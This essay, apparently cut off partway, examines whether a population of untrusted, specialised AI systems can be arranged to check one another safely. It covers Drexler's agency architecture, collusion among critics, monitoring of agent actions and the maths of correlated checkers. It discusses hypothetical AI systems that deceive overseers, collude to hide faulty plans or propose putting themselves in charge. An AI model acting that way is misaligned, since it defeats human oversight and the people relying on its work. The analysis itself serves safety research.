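# Safety with many specialised AI systems: can the whole be safe when no single system is trusted?

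## From one powerful AI to a population of AI systems

AI safety research studies how people can build and use very capable AI systems without serious harm. For most of its history, the field has focused on a single machine, more intelligent than any person, whose behaviour determines the outcome. But companies in 2026 run thousands of AI systems, many of them copies of one another and some of them specialists with narrow jobs. One proposal, older than nearly all of the technology involved, is to arrange these systems so that they check one another. People may then get safe and reliable results from the whole without trusting any single system.

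### The single-agent picture

The fear that machines might take over is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, who laid much of the groundwork for computing, wrote around 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, warned in *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers had control, people might never get it back. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, the engineer K. Eric Drexler quotes both men as examples of a long habit of treating AI safety as a contest between us and them.

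The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known modern statement of the fear. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex post that compares Bostrom's view with Drexler's, describes Bostrom's central case as a general-purpose agent that has its own goals and drives and operates independently in the world. Such an agent would be dangerous if its goals differed from people's and it was better than they were at achieving them, even if it didn't hate anyone.

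People first pictured advanced AI as a single agent because they had no advanced AI to look at, as Drexler (2018) pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London. The intelligent systems they knew were human beings, so they abstracted heavily from human beings and arrived at a rational actor that pursues a goal.

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) lists the assumptions about safety in the single-agent picture. The agent holds its goals and plans internally. The goals by default include gaining power, and the plans may be in a form nobody can read. The agent carries out the plans itself, against opposition if necessary, and it may be deceiving the people outside. They cannot veto plans they cannot read or stop an agent stronger than they are, so safety depends entirely on whether its goals were right, possibly at the first attempt. The effort to make an AI system's goals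 and conduct match what people intend is called *alignment*, and in the single-agent picture it is more or less the whole problem.

The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers developed most current safety methods with one powerful entity in mind. Its examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which someone reads the reasoning a model writes out before answering. These methods still apply when there are many systems, since somebody trained each one, but they deal with the systems one at a time.

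### Models, instances, agents

People use "an AI" to mean several different things. A *base model* is the trained network from which a company makes different products, roles and specialists. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text and data it has to work from). An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, such as running code or sending messages. The boundary of this term is not sharp. In his talk, Drexler was inclined to count any system best thought of as directed toward goals, planning, and interacting with the world. That includes a self-driving car but excludes a translation program, however much the program knows about chemistry or human motives, because it only turns one string of characters into another. A *specialist* is a system limited to a narrow task by its training, its information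 or its permissions.

Copies of an AI model are cheap because the main expense is training, which only has to be done once. Training a leading model takes months and a very large amount of computing. The result is a file of numbers, which a company that has the file can load onto as many processors as it can pay for. Running a second copy takes more hardware and electricity but no more training, whereas each additional human expert has to be trained separately.

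Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the clearest count so far. At any given moment in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering on its main internal platform, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions that month, or very roughly one every 80 seconds for each running agent. An automated monitor screens every action before it happens. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Anthropic compiled these figures itself, and they cover only one platform, but they show how little of such a population's work people can review themselves and that machines already do most of the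 checking.

OpenAI's newer report, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), values the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month, and at least $23,000 a day for the heaviest tenth of users. The upward trend is clear, but these figures don't count agents, since spending can also rise because each agent works longer or costs more. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of the memory chips that limit AI hardware production to estimate capacity over the next two years. They estimate that the hardware produced could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. This is the maximum the hardware would allow, and slow construction of data centres could delay it.

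### Multiplying is one thing, specialising another

A developer can go from one system to many in two ways, which affect safety differently. The developer can *multiply*, by running more instances of the same model, or *specialise*, by giving systems different abilities, information or permissions. Real projects usually do both.

In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* described a case of this. OpenAI and its partners ran thousands of instances of GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, over data from millions of mouse brain cells. Each instance investigated one genetic change, studying how cells had responded to it and searching the literature for an explanation. The run took 32 minutes, whereas the team estimated that people reviewing the material one change at a time would need months to a year. A single agent given the largest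 workload cited 11 scientific references, while the distributed agents cited more than 700. Human experts who did not know which reports were which preferred the distributed ones 75% of the time. These results do not show that the reports were correct, and the biological findings are still leads for laboratories to test. The run is fairly convincing evidence, though, that a population of agents can cover more material by splitting the work.

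It is much less clear that numbers alone make a population more intelligent. In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam reviewed the available experiments in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* and concluded that extra agents mostly make work faster. On harder problems, the gains from adding more agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he acknowledges having less data than he would like.

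For safety the important fact about multiplying is that an instance inherits everything in the model, faults included. If GPT-Rosalind has some false belief about how cells handle cholesterol, each of its thousands of instances presumably has it too, and asking one of them to check another will not bring it to light. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage of digital agents that they may be copies of a single base model, since this reduces misalignment within the group. It is an advantage if the aim is to get the group to work together. If the aim is for its members to catch one another out, it is closer to a defect. (Drexler, for his part, puts similarity between systems on his list of conditions that make collusion easier.)

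Specialised AI systems can differ from one another in ways that copies don't, but how much they differ depends on what the developer restricts. The most thorough proposal is Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be specified. The procedure starts with an AI system good enough at AI research to improve other AI systems. Developers ask it for the most compact system that can still learn. Particular facts take up space, so this learner should start with almost none. It should have no vocabulary, no knowledge of history, and no detailed plans concerning the outside world, because such plans also consist of particular facts. Developers then teach separate instances separate subjects from audited material, so one instance could become excellent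 at designing aircraft without learning any human language or that governments exist. After each task, developers can reset an instance to a saved starting state so that it retains nothing from one job to the next.

Drexler recognised this weakness himself. A capable learner can infer things it was never taught, and he wrote that the extent of what it could infer may be extremely hard to judge when the teaching material includes ordinary knowledge of the world.

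Developers instead train general models on enormous quantities of text and narrow them afterwards, often with little more than instructions and a choice of tools. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report: one agent coordinates, another searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs code to analyse trends. All four could be instances of one model. Drexler accepted this in 2023, when he stressed that dividing the labour does not mean dividing the competence, and that large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. Using general models makes the scheme easier to build but removes a safeguard. A system that never learned chemistry will not misuse it, but one that knows chemistry and lacks permission to order reagents is harmless only as long as the permission system works and no other system orders them on its behalf.

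### Where the idea came from

Around 1990, Drexler described some strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to Minsky, who was then chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write them up, but Drexler admits he put it off for decades.

The 2015 report dealt mainly with making specialists. It included the larger idea as one of several open questions, whether people could obtain trustworthy solutions from untrusted superintelligent systems by setting up games among them. Drexler (2019) answered that question more confidently in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report for the same institute, where one chapter heading claims that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems "can readily be avoided". He proposed that advanced AI would be a broad range of services, with agents as one class of product among others. Alexander thought that much of the 2019 thesis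 combined two older discussions, Robin Hanson's expectation of an ecosystem of many AIs and a debate about "tool AI", meaning AI that people use and that does not act by itself.

In 2022 Drexler posted the argument about collusion on the online forum LessWrong as *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) reworked the proposal for large language models, with some systems proposing plans, others criticising them and others carrying out the chosen plan in steps. The 2025 essay restates the whole position for a general audience and calls the arrangement the "AI Agency Architecture". In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues, who credit the 2019 report, extended the subject to networks of agents that nobody designed as a whole. They asked what happens if such a network develops general capability that no single member has.

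The 2019 report's forecast has been partly right. Alexander suspected at the time that there would eventually be pressure to build agents because services would be less effective, and the companies' own figures for 2026 support him, since they show the companies running agents. General models have largely replaced the separate single-purpose systems he used to illustrate Drexler's view, one for translation and another for playing Go. But the companies run a great many agents on assigned tasks, which is much closer to Drexler's population than to Bostrom's single superintelligence.

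### The claim

The claim is that people can arrange a set of AI systems so that the results are reliable even though each system might deceive them. Here, a system is *untrusted* if the safety argument does not depend on its having good intentions, though it may in fact be honest.

Drexler's version on AI Prospects concerns systems that answer questions with answers which may be plans. It assumes that developers can build systems competent enough to be worth asking and can control what information reaches each one. Several different systems then propose answers, and several others look for faults in them. A deceptive answer survives only if every critic able to expose it keeps quiet. The approach therefore depends on the critics not cooperating with the proposers, which Drexler makes explicit by calling his systems "untrustworthy but robustly non-cooperating". Most of the disagreement is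 about whether anyone can secure that non-cooperation.

This claim is about a particular kind of arrangement, which somebody has to design and maintain. People easily mistake it for the view that many systems are safer than one by default, which Drexler has never held. In 2015 he wrote that his techniques could not ensure safety by themselves, since someone could combine harmless specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities, and a chapter of the 2019 report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Tomašev and colleagues add that groups of agents may do harm that nobody could have predicted from the properties of the members, and that responsibility becomes hard to trace when many parties are involved. A large population of near-identical instances that can all message one another freely also meets several of the conditions that Drexler lists as favourable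 to collusion.

Alignment work still matters under this approach, although Drexler's wording can suggest otherwise. He calls the alignment of superintelligent entities "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety: not necessary because people can organise AI capabilities in other ways, and not sufficient because a person with bad intentions could still build something dangerous. He also concludes that the political case for restricting AI development should not rest on the supposed need for a breakthrough in alignment. Yet in the same essay he calls further progress in alignment "extraordinarily important", partly because better-aligned systems are more useful and safety will need useful systems. His argument about collusion also draws on whatever partial alignment the individual systems already have. He does not say how much of it his scheme needs, and a population made up entirely of determined,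 skilful deceivers would be a far harder case than the one he mostly describes.

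## Dividing a large task among limited systems

A company that builds a factory has different people draw up the plans, approve them, run the construction and audit the accounts. Drexler's agency architecture divides the same jobs among AI systems, a pattern he says human organisations already follow. Each system gets a limited job so that one that proves untrustworthy cannot do much harm alone.

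### The architecture at work

In the version on AI Prospects, AI models compete to write and criticise plans. Humans choose among the plans, with advice from systems that compete to identify problems. Specialised agents then execute the chosen plan in small steps, competing to deliver reliable results on budget and on schedule. Other systems monitor spending, milestones and regulatory compliance, and report to the humans, who can revise the plan.

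Drexler thinks this suits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which call for many skills over a long period. For driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions have to be quick, he is content with a single agent. A vaccine plant is close to both of his examples. Suppose a health ministry wants one that can produce 50 million doses a year, and wants it within four years and a fixed budget. The table shows one way to divide the work. (The details are an illustration, not Drexler's own.)

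| Part | Receives | Returns | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers | The ministry's requirements, the site, the regulations, the budget | A complete written plan with costs and reasons | What the other proposers wrote; which critics will read their plan |
| Critics | The plans, without their authors' names | Faults, each with evidence that others can check | Which system wrote a plan; what the other critics found |
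| Human officials | Plans, criticisms, advisers' comparisons | A choice, or a request for new plans | Nothing: they can ask for any record |
| Executing agents | One work order, such as buying six steel tanks to a specification | The finished step and its records | The rest of the plan; the accounts and passwords for other steps |
| Monitors | Invoices, inspection results and sensor readings, direct from the source | Reports to the officials | Which system did the work |

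Suppose six proposers submit plans, and a critic reports that one saves money by sharing ventilation between rooms that should be kept separate. The officials reject that plan, which is a small loss because in Drexler's model people discard most proposals anyway. They choose another and break it into several hundred work orders. Nine months later, a monitor reports that the tanks are costing 20% more than planned, so the officials stop the purchases and ask for a revision. No AI system ever has both the whole plan and the means to carry it out.

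Much of the protection comes from having the plan in writing. A single agent can hide its real plan, but here the agents that carry out the work did not write the plan, so the proposer must put anything it wants them to do in a document that critics can read first. Drexler adds that reviewers have good reason to reject a poorly explained plan. In a forum comment, he accepts that people may not be able to follow how a system arrived at its proposal, and says that understanding the proposal matters more. He concedes that humans can't necessarily understand a text just because it is in human language. A plan for a vaccine plant could run to thousands of pages, and officials might fail to recognise a harmful detail on one of them. So the scheme needs critics that can spot such details and are willing to report them.

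### What each limit is for

Bounded tasks are meant to remove the motive for gaining power. Drexler associates open-ended goals with secret plans to acquire money, computers and influence, because these are useful for almost any goal that has no end point. An order for six tanks by March, with a price limit, gives a system much less reason to seek them. But the order limits only what people have asked for. If training has left a system with a lasting aim of its own, a small task will not remove that aim, although the deadline and budget still limit what the system can do to pursue it during that job.

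Restricting information makes it harder for a system to see where its piece fits. An agent that wanted to sabotage the plant would do better if it knew which tank mattered most, and a critic that wanted to protect a particular proposer would have to recognise its plan. The effect of the restriction depends on what the system already knows. The compact learners in Drexler's 2015 report would not know that vaccines exist. A general model that receives a specification for sterile tanks can make a good guess at their purpose, so the ministry can hide the project's circumstances from it but can hardly hide what kind of project it is. Drexler doesn't regard broad knowledge as a danger in itself. A section heading in his 2019 report is "Bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge", and the same chapter gives the example of machine translation, which works better when the translator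 knows a lot about the world.

The systems are also supposed to be fixed models that carry no memory from one problem to the next. This turns a long series of jobs into what AI Prospects calls "history-blind, single-move decisions". People often cooperate because they expect to meet again and have their favours returned. A critic with no memory cannot return a favour or learn which proposers return theirs. Fixing the model also means that the system in use is the same one people tested. But a four-year project needs some form of memory. The ministry can keep the project's records itself and give each instance the extract it needs, but any record that AI systems can both write and read also serves as a memory for them, so somebody has to control what goes into it.

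Narrow permissions don't depend on a system's knowledge or goals. Ordinary software blocks any order above the purchasing account's limit, whoever places it. Deciding who sets the permissions and securing that software are separate problems.

Developers can produce some of these limits through training. They can leave knowledge out, as in the 2015 proposal, reward a model only for its performance on its current task, and stop updating it once it is in use. The other limits come from deployment: the work order, the withheld plan, the cleared context and the permissions. When a general model plays all the parts, nearly all the limits come from deployment, which makes them easy to lose. An administrator can undo one by changing a setting, whereas a gap in a model's knowledge remains when somebody copies the model. However, an auditor can read a list of permissions line by line, which nobody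 can yet do with the gaps in a neural network's knowledge.

### Tools and agents

An older proposal for keeping AI safe was to build only tools. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that limiting AI to tools cannot last, for two reasons.

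One reason is economic. People want results rather than advice, and a human who must approve each step slows everything down. Branwen illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If humans account for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. If a human supervisor causes half of a trading program's delay, for example, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. Human checkers also get worse relative to the systems they check. Branwen reports that in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, victories came increasingly from the humans' mistakes from around 2007, and some of these were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

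The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute or what to look up will learn more from the same resources. Branwen offers a proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, and then it is a tool, so it should match a tool where actions are useless and do better where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain.

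This forecast has held up well, given how many agents companies now run. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI laboratories are making their systems more agentic because customers want it. But the agency architecture already uses agents to carry out the work. Also, many of Branwen's examples of useful actions, such as concentrating on part of an input or adjusting the learning rate, take place inside the computation or during training, and a system can do these things without authority over money or machinery.

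The economic argument mainly concerns the humans who choose the plans. If the vaccine plant takes 200 weeks and the officials spend 4 of them deliberating, removing the officials saves 2%. If AI cuts the other 196 weeks to 20, the same 4 weeks become a sixth of the total, and people will ask whether the officials are needed. Drexler argues in a chapter of the 2019 report that competition gives little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems. Branwen's example of American military drones suggests otherwise, since he sees signs that operational pressure is turning their human overseers into rubber stamps. Drexler's claim seems plausible for slow, expensive projects with a few big decisions, but much less so for trading or warfare.

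*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, warns that a planning system asked for the most effective plan may well propose putting itself in charge, because it is the most capable resource its owner has. In the agency architecture, a proposer would have to write this plan down, and critics could object to it. The protection then depends on officials rejecting the plan even though it is attractive.

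### What dividing the work costs

Drexler's 2019 forecast is called *Comprehensive AI Services*, or CAIS, because the services it describes would together cover every kind of task, including developing new services. Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, says that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent.

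Ngo gives his own writing as an example of work that can't be divided. He relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and revised as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would share that impression. He also notes that people would have to specify, or at least understand, each module's job, and that networks trained as a whole were already outperforming designs with hand-made parts. If many services need the same mental faculties, he adds, it is more efficient to build one system that has them. He expected Drexler to answer that the difficult parts could be divided further, in which case their real disagreement would be about how competitive divided systems can be.

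*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tools, instructions and total computing budget stayed the same throughout. The study tested four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an agent called an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the members debate with one another. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct contact between members.

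| Tasks | Score of teams relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% (independent) to +81% (centralised) |
| Finding information on the web | −35% (independent) to +9% (decentralised) |
| Office work | −11% to +6% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% (independent), −19% (centralised) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% (independent) to −39% (hybrid) |

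The extremes are easy to explain. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six stones into place and finished in three turns. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job was necessary, and used up its budget on messages. In financial analysis, a single agent had to search filings and news one after another and could not cover enough of them, while a team could search them at the same time. The researchers also found that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds, better models will gain less from working in teams.

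In the same study, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These "trace-level" figures estimate, from the record of a run, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. For wrong answers, the researchers divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's. The result is usually between 1.1 and 1.3, but it varies widely between teams and tasks. On their scores, a centralised team failed at financial analysis 0.57 times as often as a single agent (37% against 65%), while an independent team failed at the planning tasks 1.9 times as often (83% against 43%). Teams that check work before passing it on do better on both measures.

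The study used only 20 tasks per configuration for software repair and command-line work, and newer models have overtaken all nine that it tested. Its statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason why teams might lose. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on after reading *C*. Since *M* comes entirely from *C*, it cannot contain more information about the answer:

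I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here I(*Y*; *C*) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A reader of the messages can therefore do no better than a reader of the original. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, giving a single agent the same allowance of reasoning text as a whole team. They compared it with five team designs, including debate and a team with a designated sceptic. The single agent came first or was statistically tied with the best at every allowance except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

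The inequality assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context, but real models overlook things in long or cluttered material. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with the single agent on such material. The inequality also doesn't cover agents that collect new information, as the financial teams did.

The mathematics is rather awkward for the agency architecture, because withholding information is one of its safety measures. An executing agent that receives a work order instead of the plan has *M* but not *C*. If the order leaves out something relevant from the plan, the agent will do the job worse. For example, a tank buyer has no reason to suggest a larger tank if it doesn't know that the ministry may double the plant's output in year three.

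A third experiment comes closer to Drexler's division of roles. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. The team used two to three times as much computation but only matched the single agent, with both scoring 0.739.

Ngo was right that dividing the work can worsen results, and for step-by-step tasks it does so by a lot. If he meant this as a general rule, the financial tasks show he was wrong. Building a vaccine plant involves both kinds of work. Comparing suppliers and searching regulations divide easily, but designing the production process, where each choice constrains the next, probably belongs with one system. The ministry may also find a critic worth including even if it doesn't raise the average score. All three comparisons used systems that were trying to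 do the task, and the ministry wants a critic in case one of its systems isn't.

### A dangerous system in one of the parts

Ngo's second worry was the service that combines the others. To perform arbitrary tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning ability and a long period over which to act. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He also expected pressure for efficiency to displace people. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice is no longer needed, and the consolidated system that remains might receive an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

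Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned the worry into a dilemma in July 2022, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. If people split AI into separate services, he expects one of two results. Either the split loses what makes intelligence powerful, and the services are irrelevant, or one of the services contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. (Soares addressed an "Imaginary Eric" and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the people he was answering.)

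Drexler replied in an online discussion that this objection confuses the services forecast, which describes how AI might develop, with his argument about collusion. In that argument, he does not assume that anyone has limited the systems' intelligence. He argues that cooperation among highly intelligent systems breaks down easily under conditions that people can arrange. His reply is fair to what he wrote, since the passage on AI Prospects explicitly discusses superintelligent systems. But he also in effect accepts the second half of the dilemma, that one of the parts may contain a dangerous general system and the other parts are there to keep it from succeeding. The limits on each system then matter less for weakening it than for keeping it from colluding with the others.

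The orchestrator remains the hardest part to fit in. Drexler admits in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) that a model specialised in coordination "could direct enormous AI resources" while having few capabilities itself. He suggests filtering what such a model learns in training and letting it look up the rest through channels that people control. He reasons that coordination depends more on choosing the right questions than on having the answers. This might work for the vaccine plant, where the officials can keep the important decisions. The proposal is harder to reconcile with Ngo's point that combining services for new tasks takes broad knowledge of the world.

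Soares also objected that other developers will build unified systems, which he expects to advance faster and cause a catastrophe before humans with divided systems can prevent it. Drexler's reply doesn't address this objection, but in *The Open Agency Model* he accepts that dangerous agents may emerge. He wants people to deploy systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and he grants that this may require human coordination that is hard to get. Dividing a task well can therefore make a developer's own project safer without making other developers' projects safer.

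### How the forecast of specialists turned out

Drexler's economic case for specialised models is based on how training computation grows with model size. Training computation grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers get the best results by increasing both together, so computation grows roughly with the square of the model's size. The computation that trains one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. The smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters in total, and each would take far less computation to run.

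Developers have mostly not divided large tasks among specialised systems. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler gives a reasonable explanation. A good cardiology model needs cardiologists to select the training data and judge the results, but they work in hospitals, not in AI companies, and capital turned out to be cheaper than their time. He also says he had no idea how strong and general language models would become when he published his 2019 report, which came out before GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He still expects specialisation to arrive as AI systems take over building and coordinating specialised models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to turn towards specialisation, which suggests that it hasn't yet.

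Narrow models are still used where the data differ from ordinary text or where speed and cost matter. Drexler's examples include ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. He estimates that the strongest speech recognition models have about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest robot controllers about 0.1 billion. In Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford, a general language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This arrangement is close to what Drexler predicted, although many of the specialists are conventional programs and databases.

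Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* counts the spread of systems with many components as a success for his framework. He is right about the number of components, but they differ much less than the 2019 report led readers to expect. The solver, the fact extractor and the sceptic in one of Tran and Kiela's teams are a single model with different instructions. If a ministry bought its AI from one supplier in 2026, the network that reviewed a plan could easily be the same one that wrote it, with the same blind spots.

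## How far redundancy helps when systems share their errors

A ministry that worries about one critic's blind spots can hire more critics. Engineers call this *redundancy*. Several systems do the same job, so the failure of one matters less. The calculated benefit is large if the systems fail *independently*, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another.

Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever three, four or all five of them are:

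10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Independent redundancy helps even more with finding faults, because only one checker has to catch each fault. (A *checker* is a system that looks for faults in another system's output or conduct.) If five independent checkers each miss a fault 20% of the time, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, which is about one fault in 3,000.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, holds that if voters are independent and better than chance, their majority approaches certainty of being right as their number grows. If they are worse than chance, the majority is less reliable than a single voter. For example, if each of five independent judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. In a 1956 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable automata from unreliable parts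 by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines and repeatedly taking majorities among them. He assumed that the parts fail at random and independently, which is roughly true of worn-out vacuum tubes but not of parts that share a design error.

### Votes and vetoes

Drexler's scheme works more like an alarm than an election, since a single critic with good evidence can expose a bad plan. But alarms also go off for good plans. Suppose each checker objects to 5% of sound plans and any objection blocks a plan. Twenty independent checkers then block 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of the sound plans. People can reduce this by requiring more than one objection. For five independent checkers that each miss 20% of faults and object to 5% of sound plans, the results are:

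| Objections needed to block a plan | Faulty plans that pass | Sound plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.3% |
| 3 (a majority) | 5.8% | 0.12% |

Requiring two objections is a sensible compromise only if the checkers have similar abilities. If just one of them knows enough about ventilation to spot the fault in a vaccine plant, its warning is ignored. Because the ministry's critics have to give evidence with each objection, a better rule is to let a single objection trigger an inspection by people. A false alarm then takes some of the inspectors' time but doesn't block a good plan, and no untrusted checker can stop the project by itself.

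The 64% figure also depends on the checkers making independent errors. If all twenty objected to the same sound plans, they would block only 5% of sound plans. But checkers that share these errors will probably also miss the same faults.

If officials collect each system's verdict directly, the good systems in a group of 2*f* + 1 can outvote *f* bad ones. Reaching a common decision is harder when the systems must send messages among themselves, because a bad system can send different messages to different recipients. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked on this problem, now called *Byzantine agreement*, around 1980. When messages are unsigned, 3*f* + 1 systems are needed to tolerate *f* that behave arbitrarily, so tolerating one bad system takes four in total and tolerating three takes ten.

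Without digital signatures, three parties are too few to reach agreement reliably if even one of them is dishonest. Suppose A tells C to reject a plan, and B tells C that A said to approve it. C cannot tell whether A sent conflicting messages or B is lying about what A said. Digital signatures remove this ambiguity because B cannot forge A's message, so fewer parties are needed.

Byzantine agreement guarantees that the honest parties reach the same decision, but that decision may be wrong. It also takes the number of bad parties as given. Ten instances of one model can tolerate three that somebody has tampered with, but if the fault is in the model itself, all ten have it.

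### A blind spot that every checker shares

A *shared failure* is an error or bad tendency that several systems have at once because they have a common cause. (Systems that keep quiet on purpose are a separate problem.) Suppose that with probability *b* a fault lies in a blind spot common to all *k* checkers, and that otherwise each checker misses it independently with probability *q*. Then

P(all miss) = *b* + (1 − *b*)*q*ᵏ

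Suppose all the checkers share a blind spot that hides 5% of faults (*b*), and each independently misses 20% of the rest (*q*). One checker then misses 24% of faults, three together miss 5.8%, five miss 5.03% and twenty miss 5.00%. After the third checker, almost all the remaining risk comes from the blind spot. Adding checkers can't bring the miss rate below 5%, but reducing *b* to 2% would bring it down to 2.8% with only three.

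Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same formula and measures how often many models fail at once. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model answered (5.2%). With so few joint failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. In another test, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 hard programming problems.

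Graduate-level science questions at first gave a much better result. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions, and there were 10 that no model got right. With options, at least one of dozens of models is likely to guess correctly. A critic reviewing a plan has no options to choose from, so the open-question results are probably the better guide. But these are failures to solve a problem, and noticing a fault in someone else's solution may be easier.

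Some apparent blind spots are defects in the test. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Of the 5 questions that every model missed, one required a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute.

Chen proves that a buyer with three or more checkers cannot, in general, estimate *b* by comparing them two at a time. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all faults, and any two of them both miss a quarter, exactly as independence predicts. All three might miss the same quarter of the faults, or the same eighth, or have no missed faults in common, and the pairwise comparisons would look the same. Chen also fitted statistical models to the correlations between pairs of systems on the mathematics problems. These models predicted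 that all 67 systems would fail together on about 2% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. The predictions were accurate for two systems and got worse as the pool grew.

The ministry would therefore have to test its whole panel on many plans with known faults. If the panel misses none of *n* faults, the ministry can conclude with 95% confidence only that the panel's miss rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To confirm the hopeful figure of 0.032%, the panel would have to catch every one of more than 9,000 faults. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, raises the same difficulty about software on which lives depend, arguing that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high levels of reliability such software needs.

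### How many votes a panel is worth

For a panel that votes or averages its scores, there is a simple way to express the cost of correlation. Suppose *n* judges have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of judges has correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

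*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A panel of *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *r* is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, by a formula Leslie Kish derived for survey samples in 1965. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are therefore equivalent to 9/4.52, or 1.99, independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand such judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

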